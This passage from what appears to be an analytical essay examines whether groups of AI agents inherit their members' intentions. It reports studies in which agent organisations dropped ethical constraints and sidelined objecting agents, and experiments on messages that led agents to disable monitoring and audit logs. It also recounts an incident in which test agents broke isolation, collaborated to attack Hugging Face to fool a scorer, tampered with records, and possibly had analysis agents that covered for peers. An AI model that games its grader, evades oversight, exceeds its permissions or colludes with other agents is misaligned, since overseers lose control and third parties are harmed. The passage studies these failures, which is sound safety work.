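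Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest two causes. When a manager split up a task, any constraint that it didn't write into the subtasks tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents responsible for financial projections or web searches did their part without considering ethics. The agents that raised concerns often had no effect. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it without comment, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

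This is the closest these studies come to testing Christiano's second step, from well-meaning members to a well-meaning tree. The test is imperfect because intent alignment concerns what the operator wants, and the clients wanted profitable proposals. An organisation that dropped the ethical constraints may have been trying harder to do what the client asked. The result is still evidence against a general rule that a group inherits its members' dispositions, since the same model respected constraints when working alone that it neglected as part of a group.

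The transcripts also suggest how the other readings would apply:

- Under the wide dispositional reading, the organisation did badly because it didn't compensate when a member noticed a problem.
- Under the causal-role reading, an ethical constraint couldn't guide the work of agents who never received it.
- Under the no-harmful-selection reading, the organisation is suspect because agents who objected dropped out of the conversation, which left the final proposal to those who hadn't. Nobody designed it to work that way.

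The organisation may have excluded critics because they would have prevented harm, or it may have excluded anyone who slowed the work down. An investigator could test this by adding an agent that keeps complaining about the formatting and seeing whether the organisation excludes it too.

Under the knowledge criterion, a tree knows about a harm only when a node that can affect the answer knows about it. Cutting off the one agent who understood the problem did not make the organisation innocent here, because the agents who cut it off had already received its warnings and could still affect the answer. Once they had the relevant facts, the failure was no longer an honest mistake.

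Better training of the individual model helped with some tasks but not others. The researchers repeated the experiment with the later Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents, using a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

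On the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but Shen and colleagues found no similar gap with the two GPT models they tried. One already had low ethics scores when working alone, and the other followed the instructions for group work too poorly for a fair comparison. Across 90 arrangements, the gap did not depend strongly on the organisation's structure, which mattered less than the model.

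Groups can also acquire consistent tendencies that their members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses the term "collective bias" for an additional imbalance that arises when models interact and makes a group more likely to settle on one of several equally viable outcomes. A tree might therefore make the same bad recommendation every time even if no node favours it, which is another reason not to infer a bad aim from a consistent error. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes from such results that a model's alignment can justify deploying it only if that alignment survives interaction with other aligned systems.

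### Finding the messages that matter

The transcripts in Shen's study show what the agents wrote, but not which messages made the difference. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, tests this by deleting messages and asking the model to decide again. Let h(S) be the model's support for an action when it sees only the set of messages S, measured as the log-odds of that action against an alternative. If M is the full set, then for each message i,

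necessity = h(M) − h(M without i),

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages).

Suppose two helpers in the savings tree both report that a fund's fee is low. The adviser's support for the fund is 3 with both messages, 3 with either one alone, and −2 with neither. Each message therefore has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 5. An investigator who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the recommendation depends on receiving at least one. For this reason, Chidichimo's method looks for groups of messages as well as single ones.

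In the main experiment, Chidichimo planted messages in simulated conversations so that together they supported a prohibited action, such as turning off monitoring. Across 1,670 conversations in which the messages had the intended effect, the model took the prohibited action 93% of the time. Deleting the messages the method picked out reduced this to 6%. Deleting only the most necessary message reduced it to 45%, and deleting the same number of messages at random reduced it to 88%.

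The method also worked when agents wrote their own messages. In a task about releasing software, agents switched off a compulsory audit log in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo could analyse 485 of these. Deleting the selected messages cut violations from 98% to 9%, and correct release decisions rose from 20% to 79%. In 61% of the 485 cases, each of several messages was enough on its own to support the violation. In another task, about approving requests, agents broke the rule in none of 1,800 decisions.

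These experiments bear most directly on the causal-role reading, because they identify parts of a group's communication that guide its decision. Complete explanations were harder to find than effective deletions. On tasks Chidichimo had set aside for testing, deletions left a violation rate of only 8%, but when two messages were interchangeable, the method found exactly the right messages in only 65% of cases.

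Finding out what a decision depends on also doesn't show what the group is aiming at. In recorded rounds of *Among Us*, a game in which players try to identify hidden impostors, deletions reduced votes against particular innocent players from 89% to 39% and votes against particular impostors from 92% to 54%. The method interrupts good decisions as well as bad ones, so someone still has to decide which ones to interrupt.

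It also doesn't show why an agent sent a message. In a scheduling task, adversarial agents kept claiming that one participant was away all week. Deleting the selected messages cut false answers about that person from 58% to 2%. Deletion would presumably have worked just as well if honest agents had copied the claim from an out-of-date calendar. To find out whether a message represents what the user wants, an investigator would have to rewrite it, not just delete it.

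### How METR ascribed a motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which leaves open what the agents were trying to achieve.

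The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised OpenAI's first account as saying that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

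The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In the transcripts, agents said they wanted to learn about the scorer, and in the messages, hundreds of them worked on ways to trick it.

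The order of events supports the same conclusion. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer for any task. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Since they could already produce the answers, stealing them can't have been the main reason for the attack. This resembles the causal test for intention, except that the agents, rather than an investigator, had guaranteed the outcome.

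They were also wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully just by submitting their answers. Their false belief was an ordinary mistake, but it doesn't make the attack benign. If someone had corrected it, the agents would presumably have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face and would have cheated more easily, still without trying to do the task.

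The case is clear under the knowledge criterion, because METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Chidichimo cites the incident as a reason to study how harmless-looking messages between well-aligned agents can lead to a violation. On METR's account, it is a poor example of that problem, since many individual agents knew they were doing something wrong.

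It also fits badly with the idea that future failures will be mostly random. The agents pursued much the same end for days, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack soon joined it. But Hägele and colleagues also expected reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, to become a more important research subject, and that is a fair description of what these agents were doing.

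### One agent's motive or the group's?

METR ascribes motives at several levels. It says that one coordinating agent's main objectives were to make its answer look legitimate and to hide the evidence that it had seen the answer earlier. It also says that agents in general joined to help one another, and that the attack itself seemed to have a motive.

There is some reason to take the last of these literally. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One set up a way to send information about the scorer after its own run had ended, reasoning that this would help its peers but not itself. Agents also passed work down in layers. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to the same coordinator.

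But the group's motive doesn't seem to go beyond what its members wanted. List and Pettit's interesting cases are groups that hold a goal most of their members reject. Here, the agents could say what the shared project was for and chose to help with it, so "the attack's motive" may be a convenient summary of several hundred similar motives. In Shen's organisations, many agents did a narrow job without considering the harm, so the outcome is much harder to explain by adding up what they wanted.

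It is harder to know how far to trust the chains of thought. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked output, apparently from small tests. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, and when they explained the tampering, the aim they gave was to deceive the scorer, not people. This makes the reasoning more credible but doesn't prove that an agent's stated reasons drove its actions.

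The investigators couldn't check by experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Nobody could correct the model's false belief about the scorer and watch what it did next. The investigators also couldn't study how its motives arose, because that was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine both the "motives" behind an incident and how training and deployment produced them. The quotation marks around "motives" seem appropriate while the evidence is mostly what models write.

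### The investigators' own tree

The transcripts were so long that the three researchers had to give much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed "large nested trees of sub-agents" and produced over a thousand pages of reports. This put the researchers in roughly the adviser's position, since they could only partly check the conclusions they were reading.

The analysis agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In a more worrying case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change with a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

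METR found no specific evidence that either agent had played down the deception on purpose, but couldn't rule it out. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and the investigators thought that reading about agents who helped one another might make it more likely to do the same. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. An agent could write the same misleading summary whether it was reading uncritically or protecting its fellow agents.

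The investigators got somewhat better results when they changed their instructions. This is mild evidence of honest error, since an agent covering for others would have had less reason to improve. But the investigators didn't change the instructions to test the agents' motives, and an agent that wanted to keep their trust might also have improved.

None of these studies reports testing whether an amplified tree preserves the intent of its members. Researchers could start with a model that passes tests for accepting correction and for changing its advice when the user's needs change, then build a tree from copies of it and repeat the tests on the tree. They could then distil the tree into a new model, test that, and continue for several rounds. Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison between a model and an organisation of its copies, but they measured ethics scores and did no distillation.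 Even testing the tree before distillation would be unusual, because according to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), existing safety benchmarks still evaluate individual agents, including when those agents are working in a group.
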